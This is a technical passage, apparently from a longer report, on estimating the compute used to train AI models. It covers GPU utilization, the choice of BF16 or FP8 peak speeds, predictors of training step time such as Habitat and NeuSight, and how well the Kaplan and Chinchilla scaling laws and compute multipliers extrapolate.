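A small change to the architecture can therefore affect speed much more than it affects the operation count. In *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity*, a modification called LIMe adds 0.1 to 1.2 percent to the forward-pass FLOP of a model with about a billion parameters. In two larger Llama models, a version of LIMe slowed text generation by 3 to 9 percent. The models differ in size, and the slowdown was measured in generation rather than training, but the result is still a reason to be careful about borrowing utilization from a model just because its operation count is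 similar.

Communication between chips also takes time, especially in mixture-of-experts models, because the experts that process a token may be on different chips. DeepSeek-V3's computation and communication would have taken about equally long, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Doing one after the other would have left the chips' arithmetic units idle about half the time. DeepSeek's engineers arranged for the two to overlap, but had to set aside 20 of each chip's processing blocks to handle the communication. (An H100 has about 132 such blocks.)

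DeepSeek also divided the model's layers among groups of chips that work in sequence. The later groups sit idle until the first results reach them, and the earlier groups run out of work before the step ends. Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of this idle time in a 20-second step.

Adding chips makes such losses worse unless the batch grows too. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, utilization fell from 43 to 41 percent. It fell to 38 percent when Meta trained the model on sequences of 131,072 tokens. Throughput also varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

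Recomputation lowers utilization without making the chip less busy. If a chip runs at 40 percent of its peak but repeats the whole forward pass, its utilization is 30 percent. Meta had enough memory to avoid recomputation in its ordinary training on 8,192-token sequences, and DeepSeek repeated only a few steps that needed little compute.

### From Llama 3.1 405B to DeepSeek-V3

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are a good test of whether utilization carries over between different architectures, because Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion. Both developers published enough information to check the result.

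According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. The often-quoted total of 2.788 million includes later stages. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. H800s in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for H100s, but the speed and utilization that Zhao and colleagues report imply that the H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, 989 trillion FLOP/s.

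Applying Llama's overall utilization, 34.6 percent before rounding, gives

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.346 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting the operations gives

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, partly by luck. Counting six operations per active parameter leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues put the full count at 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all of pretraining, so both estimates are about 11 percent too low.

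The two companies also seem to have calculated their chip-hours differently. DeepSeek's total is exactly its reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens. That rate matches the speed Zhao and colleagues measured during uninterrupted training, so the total apparently leaves out downtime. Meta's total is much higher than its measured speed implies, so it probably includes interruptions. A fairer comparison uses the 400 trillion FLOP/s that each of Meta's chips sustained while training was under way on 16,384 chips. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 4 percent above the full count.

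The same transfer works less well for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, even though the same company trained them on the same type of chip. Applying 35 percent to their chip-hours gives 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 44 percent more than the operation count. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the rule of thumb behind the operation count omits part of the attention calculation and image processing. Still, this error is modest for an estimate that uses only the target's chips and hours.

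### Which peak to use

DeepSeek performed most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the BF16 figure. Llama's 35 percent is a share of the BF16 peak, and DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 19 percent of the FP8 peak. Estimating DeepSeek-V3's compute from the FP8 peak and Llama's 35 percent would therefore give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, double the operation count.

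Using the BF16 peak isn't always right either. In NVIDIA's test on 576 chips, switching Llama 3.1 405B from BF16 to FP8 cut the step time from 17.5 to 11 seconds. That made training 1.6 times as fast, not twice as fast, so utilization fell from 55 percent of the BF16 peak to 44 percent of the FP8 peak. If someone applied the utilization measured in BF16 to the FP8 version's chip-hours, the compute estimate would be 37 percent too low with the BF16 peak and 26 percent too high with the FP8 peak.

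The BF16 peak probably works well for DeepSeek-V3 because the model's differences from Llama roughly cancel. FP8 made the arithmetic faster, while the mixture-of-experts design and the slower links between chips slowed training. If DeepSeek gained as much from FP8 as NVIDIA did, training the same model in BF16 would have reached only about 24 percent of the peak.

Confusion over the peak can also make a run look less efficient than it was. *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, an online discussion, includes an estimate that Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta was still training when it announced Scout and Maverick, had a utilization of 20 percent, half that of Llama 3.1 405B. But 20 percent of the FP8 peak is about 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is about as fast as the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B ran.

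Data sheets can introduce another factor-of-two error. NVIDIA's chips can skip some multiplications if two out of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, and the company also advertises peak speeds that assume this. For the H100 version in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, the BF16 peak is 835 trillion FLOP/s without this feature and 1,671 trillion with it. The lower number is the right one to use because ordinary training doesn't use the feature.

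### When the chip or the number format is missing

Many papers don't report the number format, so the estimator has to guess it from the circumstances. Epoch AI's guide suggests 32-bit arithmetic for work before 2019 and a faster 16-bit format for later large models from companies, which have engineers to tune the training program and a financial reason to do so. Academic researchers may skip this tuning. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most said they just start the run and wait.

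OpenAI's Image GPT, trained on V100 chips, shows how much depends on the guess. OpenAI gave no number format, and Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company had trained the model in 2020. The V100's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, but reaching it requires using the chip's special matrix units, which work best when the model's dimensions are multiples of eight. Epoch AI therefore chose 30 percent utilization, the low end of its usual range:

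2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100's peak is only about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, and the same calculation gives 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number format can change the answer by a factor of eight, whereas raising utilization from 30 to 40 percent increases it by only a third. Epoch AI's guess is sensible for OpenAI but would be much less reliable for a university laboratory.

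MedBERT's developers also didn't report whether they used the V100's matrix units. If the model trained at 30 percent of the 16-bit peak, its week of training took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI gives a fourfold uncertainty, so the true figure could be as low as 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That factor is smaller than the eightfold difference between the peaks, perhaps because memory can keep up better with slower arithmetic, which raises utilization.

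When the chip is unknown, the Epoch AI guide recommends using the average peak speed of the hardware that researchers used in the year the paper was published. These averages are based on only 35 papers, so they can jump from one year to the next. The average for 32-bit arithmetic rises from 9.4 trillion FLOP/s in 2018 to 68 trillion in 2019, so a paper published in January 2019 would get an estimate about seven times as high as if it had been published a month earlier.

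## Experiment: predicting training time for unseen networks and chips

Timing a reference model requires access to the chip in question, and the result may not apply to a network with a different design. Researchers have built programs that predict how long one training step of a given network would take on a given chip. They mostly wanted to help people choose which chip to rent or buy, but the predictions also help estimate training compute.

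Time and FLOP measure different things. A training step takes the same number of operations on every chip, but its duration depends on the chip, the software and the shape of the network. Suppose a run lasted a million seconds (about 12 days), and an analyst who knows the architecture and batch size counts 10¹⁷ FLOP per step. If a step should take two seconds, the run had 500,000 steps and took 5 × 10²² FLOP. If the predicted step time is 10 percent too low, the compute estimate is 11 percent too high. (Predicting the step time amounts to predicting utilization, because the analyst already has the operation count.)

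### Why operation counts aren't enough

The simplest way to predict training time is to divide the operation count by the chip's peak speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared this prediction with short timing tests for Pythia, a family of open language models. With default software settings, training would take six times as long as predicted. Better settings made training 4.3 times as fast on average with the same networks and chips.

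Their timing tests may underestimate training time. They timed three forward and backward passes and three parameter updates, then multiplied to estimate the full run, which came to 18 days for Pythia-1B on four A100 chips. The model has about a billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives at least 15 days at peak speed. Finishing in 18 days would require utilization above 80 percent, about twice what Meta and DeepSeek achieved.

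Peak speeds are also a poor guide to the differences between chips. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*, timed DCGAN, an image generator, on a T4 chip. They used the ratios of peak speeds to predict its step time on five other chips, and the predictions were off by 42 to 65 percent.

One reason is that moving data takes time too. *Predicting the Computational Cost of Deep Learning Models* (Justus, Brennan and colleagues, 2018) examines VGG-16, an image classifier with both convolutional and fully connected layers. Doubling the number of images in a batch doubles the operations in both kinds of layer. The convolutions take much longer, but the time for the fully connected layers hardly changes, because most of that time is spent moving their many weights.

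Operation counts can predict training time well for a family of similar language models. *Power Lines* (2025) found that doubling the number of parameters doubled the step time.

### Adding up the layers

Most networks combine a small number of layer types, so Justus and colleagues predicted the time for each layer and added up the results. They timed 25,000 randomly chosen fully connected layers and up to 50,000 convolutional ones on six NVIDIA chips. They then trained a small neural network to predict a layer's time from its dimensions, the batch size and the chip's specifications.

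The predictor gave mostly encouraging results when fitted to five chips and tested on the sixth. But its predicted times were too long for the V100, the newest chip, whose specifications lay outside the range of the fitting data. This is worrying for anyone studying the largest models, which usually train on new chips. The test on a whole network, VGG-16, was easier because all six chips were in the fitting data.

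*Empirical Analysis and Modeling of Compute Times of CNN Operations* (Hafeez and Gandhi, 2020) broke image classifiers down further, into individual operations. Hafeez and Gandhi fitted simple curves relating each major operation's time to the size of its input, using eight classifiers on four types of cloud chip. The average error on four other classifiers was about 4 percent, but the test used the same chips, and three of the four classifiers closely resembled ones used for fitting. For example, the test included ResNet-101, which has 101 layers, and the fitting set included versions with 50, 152 and 200 layers.

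Hafeez and Gandhi also found that leaving out minor operations and those that run on the CPU gave errors of 15 to 25 percent. Ignoring the time to move data between the CPU and the GPU gave an error of almost 30 percent for AlexNet.

Habitat, a predictor by Yu and colleagues, instead times each operation on a chip the user already has and scales the result to the target chip. If memory is the bottleneck, the time depends on memory bandwidth, so an operation that takes 10 milliseconds on a P100 (732 gigabytes per second) should take 8.1 milliseconds on a V100 (900 gigabytes per second). If arithmetic is the bottleneck, the time depends on the number of processing blocks and their clock speed. The P100 has 56 blocks and the V100 has 80, so at equal clock speeds an operation that takes 10 milliseconds on the P100 should take 7 milliseconds on the V100.

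Habitat blends the two ratios:

new time = old time × (memory ratio)^γ × (arithmetic ratio)^(1 − γ)

The weight γ is close to 1 for operations that do little arithmetic per byte and falls towards 0 for those that do a lot. This scaling fails for convolutions and matrix multiplications, because NVIDIA's software often runs them with different code on different chips. Habitat handles these operations with neural networks fitted to measurements.

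Habitat's average error was 11.8 percent across five networks and six chips. Its error for DCGAN was 10 percent, compared with 42 to 65 percent when scaling by peak speed. The networks varied widely and included a transformer and a recurrent network, but Habitat had been fitted using data from all six chips. The test is therefore good evidence that Habitat works for new networks, but not that it works for new chips.

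In *PreNeT*, Pourali, Boukani and Khazaei (2024) adapted Justus's method to transformers by adding attention, embedding and normalization layers. They also gave the predictor each layer's operation count and memory needs. After fitting it to five chips, they tested it on two others, the L4 and the RTX A4000. Its errors for individual layer types were 19 to 73 percent smaller than those of Justus's method. Both new chips have peak speeds well within the range of the first five, so this test was easier than predicting times for a chip faster than any of those five.

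Their results for VGG-16 also cast doubt on the older method. On a P100, which was in the fitting set, Justus's method was off by 82 percent in the worst case, compared with 28 percent for PreNeT. Justus and colleagues had used both the network and the chip themselves.

### Testing on a new generation of chips

Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024), in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*, ran a much harder test. They fitted their predictor, NeuSight, to five NVIDIA chips released between 2016 and 2020, then tested it on the newer-generation L4 and H100. They also tested it on the 80-gigabyte A100, which was easier because the fitting set included the 40-gigabyte version. Some of the test networks also used larger matrices than those in the fitting data.

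Before NeuSight was built, a bigger neural network was tested as a possible fix for the older predictors. Doubling the depth of Habitat's network from 8 to 16 layers reduced its error on familiar matrix sizes from 28 to 22 percent but raised its error on larger matrices from 71 to 81 percent.

NeuSight relies less on fitting and more on how chips work. A GPU splits a large matrix multiplication into equal tiles and distributes them among its processing blocks. If the result is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and each tile is 128 × 128, there are 1,024 tiles. An H100 has 132 blocks, so it needs eight rounds, while a V100 with 80 blocks needs 13. NeuSight calculates the time as

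operation time = number of rounds × time per tile

time per tile = FLOP per tile ÷ (speed limit × utilization)

The speed limit is the lower of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and the speed at which memory can supply the data. Utilization rises with the number of rounds as α − β ÷ rounds, where a neural network estimates α and β. Because NeuSight keeps utilization below 100 percent, the speed it predicts can't exceed the limit, even for an unfamiliar chip.

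Lee and colleagues compared NeuSight with Habitat and with a regression method by Li and colleagues, which extrapolates to new chips from their memory bandwidth. They refitted both older methods to the same data as NeuSight. On the three test chips, the errors were:

| Predictor | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| NeuSight | 8.1% | 28.2% |
| Li and colleagues' regression | 94.0% | 435.9% |
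| Habitat | 724.3% | 4,529.9% |

Habitat's error was about 60 times as large as in its own 2021 test. An error above 100 percent must be an overestimate, since a predicted time can't be negative. If a predicted step time is 724 percent too high, an analyst who uses it to convert chip-hours into compute gets about an eighth of the true figure. Habitat did worst on fully connected layers, with an average error of 799 percent. These layers took up about 63 to 76 percent of the time when Lee and colleagues ran language models on an H100.

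For GPT-3 on the H100, NeuSight's error was 2.3 percent, compared with 121.4 and 30.8 percent for earlier methods. But the versions of GPT-3 tested were small, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters instead of the full model's 175 billion. Lee and colleagues also took their main measurements in 32-bit arithmetic, which peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100, about a fifteenth of the 16-bit peak that large training runs depend on. In a separate test of 16-bit matrix multiplications on the H100, the average error was 13 percent.

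They also tested NeuSight on AMD chips, fitting it to the MI100 and MI210 and predicting times for the MI250. This is weak evidence about new hardware, because each half of an MI250 has the same listed specifications as an MI210. Despite this similarity, the average error in predicted training time was 15.7 percent.

### What replaced NeuSight

Newer software has made NeuSight less accurate. Programs now often fuse several operations into one, which keeps intermediate results on the chip instead of sending them to memory. *PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) explains that adding up separate operations doesn't describe these fused programs well. NeuSight also assumes that every tile in a round takes equally long, but in a language model's attention, tiles for early tokens involve less work than tiles for later ones, because each token attends only to those before it.

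PipeWeave uses a program's source code to calculate how much work each tile gives each part of the chip, and a neural network converts these figures into a time. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to six chips and tested it on five others, spanning four generations in all. The average error for individual operations was 6.1 percent on the fitted chips and 11.4 percent on the new ones. NeuSight's error on the new chips was nearly four times as large, at about 43 percent. These tests covered running finished models, not training them.

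*Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (2026) reports a similar error for NeuSight, 45 percent, and an error of 14 percent for its own method. That method imitates a slower chip by running the network on a fast chip with restricted resources, so it can't predict the speed of a chip faster than any available.

NeuSight's original test also covered only one jump between generations, from Ampere to Hopper, as *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes. *TileSight* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) included chips from the next generation, Blackwell. Its model calculates running times from a chip's measured memory and arithmetic speeds, without fitting anything to the networks' measured running times. The average error was 12.35 percent across four chips from three generations. The chip measurements take only minutes but require access to the chip.

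*Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) describes ForeSight, a predictor that profiles a program on one chip and predicts its speed on others of the same generation. The tests included only cases where both chips ran the same code for an operation, so they don't show how well ForeSight works when the code differs. Habitat had to use neural networks for those cases.

An error of 11 or 12 percent would be minor in most compute estimates. If a predicted step time were too low by NeuSight's later error of about 45 percent, the compute estimate would be about 1.8 times too high. That is still much smaller than Habitat's eightfold error, though these figures come from different tests.

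### Counting memory traffic instead of operations

Inbar and Sernau (2024), in *Time Matters*, predicted training time mainly from how many numbers the chip has to copy. They assumed that every matrix multiplication copies all its inputs. For a transformer layer with width d, feed-forward width w, h attention heads and an input of S tokens, this gives

numbers copied = S(w + 2hS) + 2d(w + 4S + 2d)

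In attention, the amount of copying can grow much faster than the operation count. Each head produces an S × S table comparing the S tokens, and copying these tables takes time. In a layer with a width of 1,024, a feed-forward width of 4,096 and 1,024 tokens, going from 8 heads to 64 adds only 0.4 percent to the operation count but increases the amount of copying by a factor of 3.8.

Inbar and Sernau trained thousands of small transformers on Google's TPU v5 chips for five minutes each. They fitted the step time as a weighted sum of copies and operations plus a constant. The formula explained 74 percent of the variation in speed and fit the larger models more closely. Copying alone accounted for nearly all of its predictive power.

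The printed formula apparently has its two main coefficients the wrong way round. As printed, the operations term for the eight-head layer above would be about two million times as large as the copying term, which contradicts the paper's main finding. With the coefficients swapped, the copying term is 18 times as large as the operations term.

They used predicted step times to rewrite the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a language model's loss to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

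loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If training lasts a fixed time T, a model with shorter steps processes more tokens. Inbar and Sernau therefore replaced the last term:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B × (step time ÷ T)^β

This version of the law predicts the loss from the network's dimensions and the time available. On 767 models trained for three hours each, it was about as accurate as the original law using the number of tokens each model actually processed. It also favours wide, shallow networks, which run faster than deep ones of the same size and so process more data in the same time.

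Memory traffic is probably a better guide to training time than arithmetic for small models on a single chip. Arithmetic becomes more important in larger models, because doubling the width, the feed-forward width and the number of tokens multiplies the operations in a layer's matrix multiplications by eight but the copying only by four. Fused attention also avoids much of the copying that the formula counts, because the comparison tables stay on the chip. Inbar and Sernau tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and never split a model across chips, so their results provide little evidence about large training runs.

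### From one step to a whole run

These predictors estimate the time per step or per pass through the data, but not the number of steps needed, which Justus et al. and Pourali et al. both left for later work. This matters for planned runs, but not for finished runs whose duration is known.

Most tests also used only one chip or a few, and waiting for other chips adds to the step time. Hafeez and Gandhi found that going from one chip to four cut the training time of one classifier by 54 percent, less than the 75 percent expected if the work were split perfectly. Lee and colleagues tested NeuSight on servers with four chips, where its average error was 7.7 percent. They also forecast the step time for GPT-3 on 3,840 servers with eight H100s each, but had no cluster of that size to check the forecast.

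The efficiency loss measured when adding chips to one system is hard to apply to another. Zoubeirou a Mayaki fitted a curve to published timings of training in which each chip processes different examples. On that curve, 64 chips work at about half the efficiency of one. In NVIDIA's test of Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, utilization fell by only about one percentage point as the number of chips rose from 576 to 2,304.

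Simulators built for large training runs can be very accurate when they use real measurements. *LM-SimBench* (2026) compared two of them on six ways of training a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. Calculon, which relies on formulas, had an average error of 8.9 percent. The other, vTrain, used measured operation times and was off by 1.9 percent.

*A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) describes one of the few tests on thousands of chips. Its system, PrismLLM, runs the actual training program on a few GPUs and emulates the rest of the cluster. The researchers compared its predictions with real training steps on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 GPUs. In tests where some machines ran slowly, the average error was 0.65 percent. A developer can use this method before starting a large run, but an outsider rarely has the training program or the same chips.

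## Experiment: how much training a different size or architecture needs

To estimate how many steps a new model will need, researchers train small models, measure the loss each one reaches, and extrapolate to the target size. This can work well when the large model is a scaled-up copy of the small ones, but it is much less reliable when the architecture changes too.

### From a target loss to a compute estimate

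Researchers usually train small models at several compute budgets and record the lowest loss at each budget. With good training settings, the points lie close to a curve of the form

loss = E + k ÷ C^γ

C is training compute, and E, k and γ are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text isn't perfectly predictable. The exponent γ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

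A developer who wants a particular loss can invert the curve. The simplest way is to start from a reference run that lies on it:

target compute = reference compute × ((reference loss − E) ÷ (target loss − E))^(1/γ)

The Chinchilla law supplies numbers for an example. It reduces to the curve above if the developer always splits the compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. With the constants listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, E is 1.693 and γ is 0.1548. A run of 7.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP then reaches a loss of 2.60. To reach 2.00, the developer needs

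(0.907 ÷ 0.307)^6.46 ≈ 1,090

times as much compute, or about 7.7 × 10²² FLOP.

This is roughly a thousandfold extrapolation, and the effect of a small error in γ grows with the size of the extrapolation. If the true γ is 10 percent lower and the curve still passes through the reference run, the target takes 2.2 times as much compute as the estimate. With the same error, that factor would be 1.3 for a tenfold extrapolation and 4.6 for a millionfold one.

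An error in E can do more damage, because the target loss may be close to it. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 to correct what they considered errors in the original fit. They got a higher floor, 1.817, and a higher exponent, 0.178. Inverting both curves gives:

| Target loss | Original constants | Refitted constants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
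| 2.00 | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 |
| 1.90 | 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21 |

The two curves also agree to within 5 percent at a loss of 3.0, so someone with only small runs could not choose between them. Even rounding the constants changes the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the original constants rounded to two decimal places, and its formula gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for a loss of 2.00, about 40 percent more than the unrounded version.

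These figures are also minimums, because they assume the best split between parameters and tokens. With the original constants, the best split for a loss of 2.00 is about 16 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens. A model a quarter of that size could reach the same loss, but it would need 9.4 trillion tokens and 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times as much compute. Developers often accept the extra training compute because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Anyone who estimates compute by inverting the curve without knowing the model's size will therefore tend to guess too low.

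A better formula does not always improve predictions far outside the range of the fitted runs. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several sets of published runs. In one set, the formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside the range, and in another it was about six times. In the first set, a new formula cut the error inside the range by almost half but left the error far outside it nearly unchanged.

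### GPT-4's loss forecast

The best-known success of this method is a forecast for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. It fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models that it had trained in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The loss was for predicting OpenAI's own computer code, which wasn't in the training data. (OpenAI also forecast some coding test scores from smaller models.)

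OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate, and its chart supports this, but the report doesn't give the size of the error. The report also omits GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company can use the curve to make estimates for another model.

Forecasting loss from compute is easier than estimating compute from loss. On the original Chinchilla curve, lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.98 takes about 1.5 times as much compute. A 1 percent error in loss is therefore small for a loss forecast, but it would put a compute estimate off by a factor of about 1.5.

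OpenAI also made its forecast under unusually favourable conditions. Tuning a run as large as GPT-4 by trial and error wasn't practical, so OpenAI first built training methods that behaved predictably at many sizes. Someone who borrows a curve from another developer's models can't count on the same predictability.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.5. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer who followed Kaplan would use about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as many tokens, while one who followed Chinchilla would increase both about 32-fold. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

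Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement to details of the small runs. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They first imitated Kaplan's setup and got an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting their result to 0.73. Then they changed the setup step by step:

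| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's operations | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for about 10 percent of the operations in the largest of these models but about 90 percent in the smallest, so leaving it out made the small runs appear to use far less compute than they did.

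Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small compute budgets, the best run would have finished around the end of warmup or earlier, so the small models had to train for longer than they should have.

The last correction mainly concerns batch size. With Kaplan's batches of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few.

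Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training, but it turned out to have little effect on the exponent. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes most of the difference to the omitted embeddings. Simulating runs in Kaplan's size range without counting embeddings gives an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, even though the simulation uses the Chinchilla formula. The two explanations are compatible, partly because they address different numbers. The simulation is meant to explain Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues get 0.72 when they tune the optimizer but keep Kaplan's warmup and counting method.

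The mistake is worrying for someone estimating compute because it was nearly invisible at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's split if the Chinchilla law is correct. By this formula, the developer wastes almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but uses 1.8 times as much as necessary at 10²¹ FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³ FLOP.

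Another problem with Kaplan's loss curve was that it had no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives its exponent as 0.050, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, however low it already is. On the original Chinchilla curve, a tenfold increase in compute cuts a loss of 2.00 by less than 5 percent. A curve without a floor can fit small runs well and still badly underestimate the compute needed to reach a low loss.

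Careful tuning fixes much of this. Porian and colleagues' tuned runs followed a smooth curve with a floor, and a new run of about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP matched it. Curves from their untuned runs extrapolated poorly. The test is modest, since the new run used only about three times as much compute as the largest budget in the original experiment. But it suggests checking whether a developer's small runs follow a predictable trend. If they don't, the settings may be wrong for some sizes.

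### Predicting differences instead of totals

Developers often want to know whether a change to a model will help, and don't need the full loss curve. They can test the change on a proxy, a version of the model that takes less compute to train, and assume the effect carries over to the full model.

Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, tested this at Meta on two recommendation models, which predict what people will click on. They made scaled-down proxies of the models, for example by using less data, fewer layers or shorter vectors, and compared each changed proxy with an unchanged one. This took 79 to 88 percent less compute than full-scale training.

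The experiment measured errors relative to the noise between repeated runs of the same model. On the smaller model, for 14 changes not used to build the predictor, assuming that the proxy's result would carry over gave an average error of 0.87 times the noise. A statistical method that extrapolated the proxies' learning curves reduced this to 0.74 and correctly ranked all six changes whose effects were larger than the noise.

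The larger model takes about 35 times as many operations per forward pass. For this model, the simple method's error rose to 2.2 and 1.8 times the noise on two click predictions. Extrapolating the learning curves brought both errors back below the noise, to 0.70 and 0.75 times its size, but this test covered only seven changes.

These are good results for a developer choosing among changes, but they are weaker evidence about long extrapolations, because saving 79 to 88 percent means the full run is only five to eight times as large as the proxy. Wesanekar and colleagues also predict differences in performance between two versions of a model, not the compute either version needs to reach a given loss. Converting those differences into compute requires a loss curve.

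### Fixed targets and compute multipliers

A new architecture can change both the operations per example and the number of examples needed. A compute multiplier combines both effects by dividing the compute a reference method needs to reach a given performance by the compute the new method needs to reach it. If a standard network needs 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and a new design needs 2 × 10²¹, the new design's multiplier is 5.

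Effective compute is the amount of compute the reference method would have needed to match a model's performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute times the multiplier. The new design has a multiplier of 5, so a model trained with it using 2 × 10²¹ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²² FLOP, and confusing the two figures would cause a fivefold error.

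In an early measurement of this kind, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer classifiers until they matched the accuracy of a reference model, AlexNet, from 2012. The target was 79.1 percent, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that target.

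They also split the savings into the two ratios that an estimator needs:

| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Scaling AlexNet's training compute by operation count alone would give an estimate for GoogLeNet that is more than ten times too high. GoogLeNet performs about 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, so the estimate would be 2.6 times AlexNet's compute. But GoogLeNet needed less than a quarter of AlexNet's compute, because it reached the target in an eleventh as many passes.

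The figure of 44 depends partly on training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the figure to 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks, which often made them look two to four times as efficient. Before that change, many of them reached the target accuracy exactly when the schedule cut the learning rate. Smoothing hardly affected their final accuracy, so the effect of such an adjustment can depend heavily on which accuracy is chosen as the target.

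A multiplier measured at AlexNet's accuracy doesn't show how much compute AlexNet would have needed to match EfficientNet's final accuracy, or whether it could have done so at all.

### When scaling curves have different slopes

A single multiplier works for every target if the new method's curve is the old one shifted towards less compute, but the multiplier changes with scale if the curves have different slopes.

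Suppose that architecture A's loss above the floor is 1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and falls as C^−0.100. Architecture B has the same loss at 10²⁰ FLOP, but its loss falls faster, as C^−0.125. The two invented curves cross at that point, and inverting them gives:

| Loss above the floor | Compute for A | Compute for B | B's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.16 | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP | 1 |
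| 0.316 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 |

In a small experiment, B needs ten times as much compute as A, so it looks like the worse choice. An analyst who applies that multiplier to a target that takes A 10²⁵ FLOP would estimate 10²⁶ FLOP for B. B actually needs 10²⁴ FLOP, so the estimate is a hundred times too high, even though both small-scale measurements were perfect.

In general, B's multiplier grows as A's compute raised to the power of one minus the ratio of the exponents. That power is 0.2 here. B's effective compute, measured against A, also grows faster than its actual compute. Doubling the actual compute multiplies the effective compute by about 2.4 at any scale.

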